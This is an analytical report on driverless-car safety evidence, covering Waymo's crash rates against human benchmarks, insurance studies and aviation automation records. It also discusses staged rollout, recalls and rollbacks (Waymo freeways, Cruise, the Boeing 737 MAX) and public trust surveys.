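The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Since Waymo counts its own cars individually, it has to count human drivers' cars the same way. Dividing the national number of crashes by national mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are on this measure.

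The improvement varies by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 7 with pedestrians against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists against an expected 65. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than expected for human drivers, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but has less control over whether the one behind hits it.

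### An independent count

Waymo raises the human injury count to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS instead counted only the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would have reported.

One study narrowed 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, to 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. From the description of each crash, it judged 159 to be reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval, 60 to 75) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

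Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the federal records give the researchers' judgement some support. Those records mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes the researchers considered reportable and 16 per cent of the rest.

Some of the detailed results rest on very few crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate in Austin and 19 per cent higher for crashes with cyclists, but it had only two crashes in Austin and three with cyclists, so neither figure is good evidence of a problem.

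In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo's hub shows 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap exists because the two figures measure different outcomes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures imply a reduction of about 76 per cent. Much of the rest comes from different benchmarks for human drivers. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark, which is weighted towards the busy streets its taxis use and adjusted for unreported crashes, is 6.71 per million miles.

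Weighting by district is reasonable, because a taxi in central San Francisco should be compared with people driving there, not in the suburbs. But a large part of the city's 90 per cent then comes from an estimate of human risk that is hard to check. Waymo's own injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. The percentages therefore differ between cities more because of the benchmarks than because of how Waymo's cars perform.

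### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes is open to challenge because it uses NHTSA's estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach police records, and that share may vary from city to city. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 per cent to about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison, which has no such adjustment, also shows a reduction of 82 per cent.

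A robotaxi often has no one inside who could be injured. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious crashes of all American operators. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes, compared with 44 per cent of those where the driverless car had passengers and 66 per cent of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. They do not explain why Waymo has so few crashes, and they should not reduce its count of airbag deployments, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

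Robotaxis create another risk because they may add traffic by driving empty between customers. But at Waymo's present injury crash rate, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced before they were in more injury crashes.

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but too lenient for judging whether they drive as well as they should. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

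Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and a van swerves into a lamp post, the comparison does not count the crash against Waymo. Police data do not count such crashes against human drivers either, so the omission is consistent, but it matters more if driverless cars stop unexpectedly more often than people do.

The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, which may make Waymo look worse relative to human drivers. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41 per cent of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human ones.

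### The trend as mileage grew

After 7.1 million rider-only miles, Waymo's researchers reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent fewer after 220 million miles, in March 2026, and the figure was the same after 271.3 million, in June. The reduction has held steady while mileage grew almost fortyfold and the service moved into new cities and busier streets.

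Waymo's rate of airbag crashes appears to have fallen. Its hub includes an earlier figure of 34 such crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The latest total is 80, which leaves 46 over the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. Some of the fall may come from Waymo's periodic changes to its method.

Waymo's totals for serious crashes appear not to have changed between March and June 2026. Human drivers would have had about eight such crashes over the distance its cars drove in that period. The totals may still change, because Waymo lists a case as unknown until it has obtained the police report.

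Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check for the earlier period. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. But there were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, so the difference could be chance. The data for 2021 and 2022 are too sparse to show a trend, since Waymo had one crash in less than a million miles over the two years combined.

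### Insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems of comparing crash reports because they come from people outside the company who think it owes them money. In their first study, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 3.8 million driverless miles and found no injury claims and 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers.

Their second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to Jang, it found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims, reductions of 88 and 92 per cent. Human drivers would have had roughly 75 and 25 over the same distance. The researchers also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which often have emergency braking and other recent safety features. Compared with these cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains very little of its advantage.

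Liability claims depend partly on fault, which helps explain why they fell further than crashes. If another driver rear-ends a stationary Waymo, the collision counts as a Waymo crash but will not usually lead to a successful claim against the company. The main weaknesses are that Waymo took part in both studies and that there were only two injury claims.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

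Waymo is the only American operator that publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In the IIHS data, Cruise had 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes, 41 of them with no driver on board, and Zoox had 10. These counts cannot be compared with Waymo's 89 because nobody outside Cruise and Zoox knows how far their cars had driven.

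Outside estimates are too rough to replace the missing mileage figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses two estimates of Waymo's share of American driverless mileage, 49 and 68 per cent. At 49 per cent, all the other companies together have driven slightly further than Waymo. At 68 per cent, they have driven less than half as far as Waymo, and the same number of crashes would give them a crash rate more than twice as high as under the lower estimate.

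News reports are an even poorer substitute. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, collected 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents spanning more than ten years from a database built on media coverage. The incidents entered the database an average of 170 days late. A rise in such reports may mean that the cars are more dangerous, that there are more of them, or that journalists are more interested.

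Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. In rear-end crashes, human drivers as a group hit another vehicle from behind as often as they are hit. Driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Without Waymo the figure was 14, but there were so few crashes that it could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 45. Driverless cars also had a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than human drivers did, and a smaller share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path.

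A car can have a good mix of crash types and still crash often. If it brakes abruptly, for example, other cars would hit it from behind more often, which would improve its ratio. Jang had a language model classify the crash descriptions, which the operators write. The model identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the physical evidence showed the driverless car hitting something, apparently because it followed the companies' wording. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the points of impact recorded in the reports.

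Tesla's robotaxis are largely missing from this evidence. Both studies' comparisons with human drivers end in 2024, before the Austin service began, and Tesla drove many of its early miles there with an employee on board. Its crash reports cannot be used to calculate a driverless crash rate without separate mileage for supervised and driverless operation. Even less is known about Chinese services such as Baidu's Apollo Go, which the American reports do not cover. A fair comparison would need crash and mileage records from the Chinese cities where the services operate, along with human-driver data that use the same definitions.

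Waymo's results are weak evidence of what other companies' software can do. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system that many researchers use, in simulated city traffic. It passed 6 of 14 basic driving tests and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. Autoware is not a commercial taxi service, and its developers have since fixed one of the faults the testing exposed.

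### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Aviation has a much longer record. Airbus sorts jet airliners into four generations. The third, from the early 1980s, brought electronic displays and computers that manage the flight path. The fourth began in 1988 with the Airbus A320, in which the pilots' commands pass through computers. Flight-envelope protection in these computers blocks commands that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply.

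Over the past ten years, third-generation aircraft have had 0.12 to 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.04 for fourth-generation aircraft, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The fourth-generation figure excludes the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Fourth-generation aircraft would still have the lower rate if that crash were included.

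The A320 had serious accidents in its early years. In 1990, one crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after an automatic mode unsuited to the approach kept its engines at idle. In 1992, another hit a mountain near Strasbourg. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, because the two settings looked alike on the display. Airbus later changed the display.

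Few A320s were flying at the time, so two fatal accidents produced a high rate. Such an early rise can be partly chance, but the details of these crashes suggest that pilots were also still learning what the automation was doing. If so, Airbus might have found the confusing display with fewer aircraft in service if it had introduced the A320 more slowly, though the fault might also have taken longer to appear.

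It is hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from automation. Newer aircraft also have better engines and terrain warnings, and the airlines that buy them may have better training and maintenance. In *Fatal Accidents*, Airbus credits both the new technology in each generation and continuous smaller improvements. Airbus makes fourth-generation aircraft, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

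Envelope protection should mainly prevent pilots from losing control in flight. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fatal loss-of-control accidents are 91 per cent rarer in the fourth generation of aircraft than in the third. The fourth generation had none in the last decade. In contrast, Aerossurance's *Airbus Report*, a consultancy's summary of the record up to 2013, noted that aircraft continued to run off runways at much the same rate. Better airlines and crews should have reduced both kinds of accident, so the much larger fall in loss-of-control accidents is good evidence that the technology helped.

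The protection has limits. Air France 447 was a fourth-generation aircraft, but it lost its stall protection along with its airspeed readings. Automation can also cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, an automatic system acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Envelope protection, like emergency braking, leaves the person in charge and intervenes only when something is about to go wrong. Unlike an autopilot or a Level 2 car, neither gives the person a reason to stop paying attention, which may be why their benefits are easier to find in the records.

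### Does staging deserve the credit?

Waymo expanded in stages and has a low crash rate, but this does not show that the stages made its cars safer. The company also uses unusually expensive sensors and detailed maps, and has spent more than fifteen years on development. It might have had as low a crash rate with a faster rollout. Cruise also expanded in stages under California's permits, but had to stop in 2023.

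No experiment has randomly assigned companies to fast and slow rollouts, and the existing records are a poor substitute for one. Developers usually start in easier places. Waymo opened in Phoenix before San Francisco, and on the streets it uses, human drivers have less than a third as many injury crashes per mile in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Developers are also more likely to expand after a period with few crashes, which may be partly luck, so the next stage can look worse even if the software has not changed. The software also keeps improving, which makes later stages look better. Companies that fail stop driving, so the survivors account for a growing share of the miles.

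The records allow a rough estimate of how Waymo's slow start affected the number of crashes. If Waymo had driven its 2024 mileage, about 40 million miles, a year earlier at its 2023 crash rate, it would have had about 70 police-reportable crashes instead of the 47 it had in 2024. Human drivers would have had about 160 over the same distance, so faster deployment would have prevented crashes overall if the robotaxis had replaced human driving mile for mile. Similarly, in a RAND model cited on Waymo's hub, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

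That argument relies on hindsight. In 2020 Waymo had far too few driverless miles to show that its cars were safer than human drivers. A regulator who let every developer expand quickly then would have taken the same risk with companies whose cars were less safe. The case for staging is strongest when nobody can yet tell safe systems from unsafe ones, and it weakens as a company's record grows.

A fair test of the pace of expansion would give similar districts the same software and randomly assign some to expand quickly and others slowly. Researchers would then compare injuries on all the streets involved, including those caused by human drivers whom robotaxis had not yet replaced. At Waymo's present injury crash rate, each group would need roughly 70 million miles for a good chance of detecting a rate half as high in one group as in the other, and more than 500 million to detect a 20 per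 cent difference. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, the two groups together would need about five years to reach the larger figure.

Even this trial would not measure how much a company learns by deploying slowly, which is supposed to be one of staging's main benefits. If cars in a fast district reveal a fault, the company will fix it in the slow districts too, so both groups benefit. To measure the learning, researchers would have to randomise whole companies, and there are too few of them.

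Changes in the law allow a more practical comparison. In April 2026, California began requiring extra test miles before each expansion, while some other states have no such rule. Researchers could compare the first months of new services in California with those in similar cities elsewhere, before and after the change, keeping the company and software the same. They would need each company's mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles kept separate. Teoh and colleagues have recommended that regulators require these figures. Only Waymo currently publishes mileage that would allow even part of the comparison.

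## How a stage is halted or reversed

In November 2026, Waymo had to take its cars off every American freeway where they carried passengers because they had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for roadworks. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and these incidents did not affect the company's injury rate because nobody was hurt. But road crews work on foot in those lanes, and a car at freeway speed could kill them.

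*Rollback* is a return to tighter limits after a stage has gone wrong. It has five steps: someone detects the problem, someone reports it, the company or a regulator narrows what the system may do, the company fixes the fault, and the company earns the wider permission back. The order can vary, because a company can often correct its software before it formally reports the fault.

### Waymo's year on freeways

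Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Knutsson (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Problems began the following April. The spring entries in the table come from Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November entries come mainly from Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, which the manufacturer must then fix. If the defect is in software, the cars don't have to go back to a garage.

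| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | On six occasions, drove past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
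| 5 and 6 November | Three cars entered a closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then left freeways nationwide |

Each fix addressed the most recent failure. In Phoenix the cars had missed signs for planned closures, so Waymo worked on its information about closures. In the Bay Area the software had failed to recognise the roadworks or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. The June update addressed both faults, slowed the car whenever the software detected a possible construction zone, and gave remote staff more ways to help.

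The cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The latest recall documents list eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo seems to have fixed the problem on particular routes into roadworks but not in general, though the newest failures may have a different cause.

### Detecting and reporting a fault

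In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's own monitoring caught a different fault. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a stopped school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, the sign that signals traffic to wait while children cross. NHTSA opened an investigation 25 days later. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt.

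NHTSA learns of crashes more reliably than of incidents without a crash, because a federal order requires operators to report crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the agency opened an investigation that month based on such a report (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

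Outsiders partly filled this gap. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Such records are valuable to a regulator because the company does not control them. But they exist only for some hazards; few roadworks, for example, are filmed.

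Recall reports can also come late. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists, but it usually makes that determination itself. Waymo's Safety Board did so on 8 June, three weeks after the Bay Area incursions, and the company filed its report on 12 June (NHTSA, 2026). The delay did little harm because Waymo had already restricted freeway driving on 19 May. Another company could keep its cars on the freeway while it deliberated and still claim to have met the deadline.

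### Narrowing the permission

Waymo owns its cars, so it can change what they do without waiting for customers to install anything. Its internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May incursions. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to SFist (2026). Passengers in Phoenix could still ride on city streets. The day before the freeway pause, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater.

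A staged rollout makes this kind of partial retreat easier. Waymo had added freeways as a separate step, with separate checks, so it could remove them and return to a service it already knew how to run. Finding the right limit can take more than one attempt, however. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy for flooding (NHTSA, 2026), but a month later it still had to suspend service in four cities.

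Five days after the incident on Interstate 280, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit but did not suspend it, so the street service continued. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that the incursions had continued despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo's choice was sensible, since there was no reason to expect the cars to handle roadworks better in Arizona. NHTSA can order a nationwide recall, but only after it has investigated and given the company a chance to respond. California could act quickly but only within its borders,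 so a quick nationwide halt depended on Waymo's cooperation.

Potter reports that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. According to KQED, the California order also covers testing, so the tests may be taking place in other states. Waymo has returned to an earlier stage on freeways while its street service remains at a later stage.

Regulators would hesitate more to halt a service if they could only switch the whole of it on or off. If Waymo's whole service were halted and human drivers covered its present mileage, they would have about a dozen more injury crashes a week than Waymo's cars do, at the rates on the company's safety hub. Closing only the freeways to Waymo's cars would avoid most of those extra crashes. California's new rules also allow much narrower orders that cover only an emergency area, and a company whose cars ignore one risks having its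 permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its fallback required, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres) underneath it.

Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, Cruise showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the company concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm also found that staff who knew about the dragging had not pointed it out and had relied on the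 video to show it.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

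A comparison of Cruise and Waymo cannot isolate the effect of candour, because Cruise's crash caused serious injuries and Waymo's freeway incursions caused none. The timing of Cruise's suspension is better evidence. Officials knew by 3 October that a robotaxi had hit a badly injured woman, and they let the fleet operate for three more weeks. They suspended it after they learned that the robotaxi had also dragged her, which was new information about both the software and the company. The penalties that followed concerned reporting alone. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and a further $500,000 after it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

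Candour also helps the regulator restrict only the part of a service that is at fault. The DMV could leave Waymo's street service open because it had reason to think the fault lay in how the cars handled freeways, and it relied partly on Waymo for the evidence. Once officials discover that a company has withheld one important fact, they cannot tell what else it has withheld. A narrow limit might then miss the real fault, so a full stop is safer.

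This gives companies a reason to report problems early, but only if regulators respond to honest reports with proportionate limits. If every disclosure led to a suspension, companies would have more reason to keep quiet. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers but never again carried the public without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

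### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo traced the school-bus fault to two features that were harmless separately. It had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December. It acknowledged 12 related traffic citations and reported no collisions in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

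Waymo was confident in the software fix. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, well after every car had the new software.

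In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what had caused the later school bus incidents. Most of the incidents it identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

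The update may have helped despite NHTSA's count, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the corrected software had been on the road much longer. If the cars illegally passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. A fair test would compare the share of stopped buses that the cars passed in each period, and would separate the original fault from any new one. Waymo's lack of citations since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone seeing the violation.

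A high completion rate for a software update doesn't show that the new code works. This is true of Tesla's Autopilot recall and of Waymo's update, which reached its whole fleet in 12 days, far faster than any garage could have managed. A mechanic can inspect a replacement brake hose, but can't check new code in the same way.

### Earning the permission back

In June, Waymo decided for itself when to return to freeways. NHTSA does not normally approve a remedy before a company uses it, and the recall filing describes what the new software does without giving any test results. California has now set a stricter condition. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the agency has set no timetable.

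Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on the remedy. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

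Counting different closures would test the freeway fix better than counting miles, which are also a poor measure for power cuts. The closures should be different because the 13 incursions in the spring took place on only three days, and several cars probably failed at the same closures. By the 3/n rule used for crash-free miles, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures without an incursion to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could collect many of these with a specialist at the wheel, as long as it counted each intervention that kept a car out of a closed lane as a failure.

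### How small steps got past review

Reviewers can check a small change more easily than a large one, but they may also examine it too narrowly. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967. Under this procedure, reviewers concentrate on what has changed since the previous model, and the manufacturer can keep some older standards for the rest. Reusing a proven design is reasonable, but small increases in risk can compound. A reviewer might accept a 5 per cent increase each time, but after ten such changes the last version would be 63 per cent riskier than the first.

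The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like the earlier 737, Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for one of the readings, so that a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

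Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. It also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents, and that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of MCAS.

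Waymo's school-bus fault also arose when engineers changed something else and made an old feature dangerous. In both cases, a review of only the latest change would probably have missed the danger. Reviewers also need to compare the new version with a fixed baseline and reassess a whole function whenever it gains more power or starts receiving different information.

The first MAX crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA responded by reminding pilots how to switch off the motor that moves the tail, and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

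The FAA's first measure was quick and narrow, but it relied on pilots carrying out an emergency procedure while several alarms sounded, so passengers remained exposed to the fault. Waymo's freeway ban keeps its cars away from freeway roadworks. Boeing had no equivalent restriction because MCAS could activate on an ordinary flight. The aircraft also needed MCAS to meet the handling rules, so airlines could not keep flying with it turned off.

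The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months in the United States. Before the FAA lifted it, Boeing had to make the MCAS flight-control software compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too far, and never overpower the pilot. Airlines had to train their pilots in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. EASA, which would normally have relied heavily on the FAA's work, carried out its own review of MCAS and the rest of the flight controls. It did not let the aircraft return until January 2021.

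## Public and user trust during a gradual rollout

By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 220 million miles with no human driver and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 71 per cent said they would not be comfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Most Americans were still wary more than five years after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public, although staged deployment is supposed to build familiarity.

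### The argument for gradual acceptance

Merat, Madigan and Nordhoff (2017), in *Human factors, user requirements, and user acceptance of ride-sharing in automated vehicles*, recommend introducing the vehicles in increments and giving people hands-on experience at each stage. The case for doing so rests on four claims:

- People come to trust a system by using it.
- Small steps let them use it while little is at risk.
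- Trust earned at one stage carries over to the next.
- Public trust makes the next approval easier to get.

Trust is a willingness to rely on a system without being able to check everything it does, while acceptance is a willingness to use it or to have it on the streets. The Harris Poll UK's *We’ll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* found that more Britons were willing to try a driverless taxi than were comfortable with the idea. In the United States, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it.

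People can have reasons to ride in a driverless car other than how well it drives. LABarometer, a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in early 2026, found that 23 per cent thought driverless cars safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 per cent for Uber and Lyft. Only 9 per cent thought driverless cars safe from accidents.

### Riders and non-riders

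Surveys consistently find that people who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who have not. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. The table compares Pew's results with those of that survey and of JD Power (2024), a consumer research company.

| Survey | What people said | Riders | Non-riders |
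|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% |

People who ride in autonomous vehicles are a self-selected group. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8 per cent of people aged 25 to 44 had taken a ride, compared with 1.1 per cent of those 65 or older. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education.

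Self-selection could account for the whole gap between riders and non-riders. About 25 per cent of adults in that survey said they would be comfortable riding alone. Suppose they felt that way before any ride, and that one in five of them had tried one, compared with one in forty of the other adults. Then 72 per cent of riders and 21 per cent of non-riders would say they were comfortable, even if no ride had changed anyone's mind.

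Studies that question the same people before and after a ride are better evidence. In *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave 30 people their first ride in an automated vehicle, a driverless Pony.ai taxi in Guangzhou. After 15 kilometres of city driving, their average trust had risen by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval, 0.34 to 1.13). *Acceptance and Trust* (2023) also reports an increase, with drivers' average trust rising from 4.84 to 6.12 after they tried an automated car in real traffic.

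The Guangzhou participants were young, averaging 25 years old, and two experimenters rode with each of them. Nothing went wrong on any of the trips. A bad ride might have the opposite effect, and *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) points out that most earlier studies ignored differences in ride comfort.

An Iowa trial came closer to a staged rollout. Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022), in *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, took 85 people aged over 65 on a 90-minute route with a safety driver at the controls. Over three phases, engineers raised the share of the route that the shuttle drove itself from 58 to 93 per cent. Riders trusted automated vehicles more after the trip than before it, and the increase did not differ detectably between phases. Each phase had different riders, so the trial could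 not show whether a person's trust would last as automation increased. Mason and colleagues also acknowledge that people reluctant to ride probably did not take part.

These studies make it likely that a smooth ride raises trust, at least for a while and among people willing to try one. They don't show how long the effect lasts.

Living near robotaxis seems to build less trust than riding in them. JD Power found that 34 per cent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding, compared with 20 per cent of non-riders generally. However, companies choose which cities to operate in, and residents of those cities may have been more open to robotaxis from the start.

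### Small steps and other people's risk

People's comfort with self-driving cars depends on the conditions and the task. Neiss reports that the 666 Americans polled by DHM Research in April 2026 were most comfortable with driverless cars where speed limits were low and least comfortable in snow or ice. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), a survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, 54 per cent had high trust in a self-driving car to collect food but only 31 per cent to transport children. A developer that starts on slow streets in good weather therefore starts where people object least.

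Each small step in a rollout is voluntary for the people on board, but pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers encounter the cars without having agreed to take part. In J.D. Power's first robotaxi study, in 2023, only 27 per cent of non-riders were comfortable sharing the road with robotaxis. Carrying cargo first protects passengers but does little to reassure other road users. In the company's 2026 survey, people were more comfortable with self-driving vehicles carrying goods than with any other use in the survey, but only 16 per cent were comfortable sharing the road with a driverless lorry.

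### Does trust carry over?

In 2016 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, found that drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were on average 75 per cent more likely to trust the technology than those without. AAA took this as a sign that gradual experience with such features could ease people's fears of driverless cars, according to Automotive Fleet. But people who buy these features probably trusted them more to begin with.

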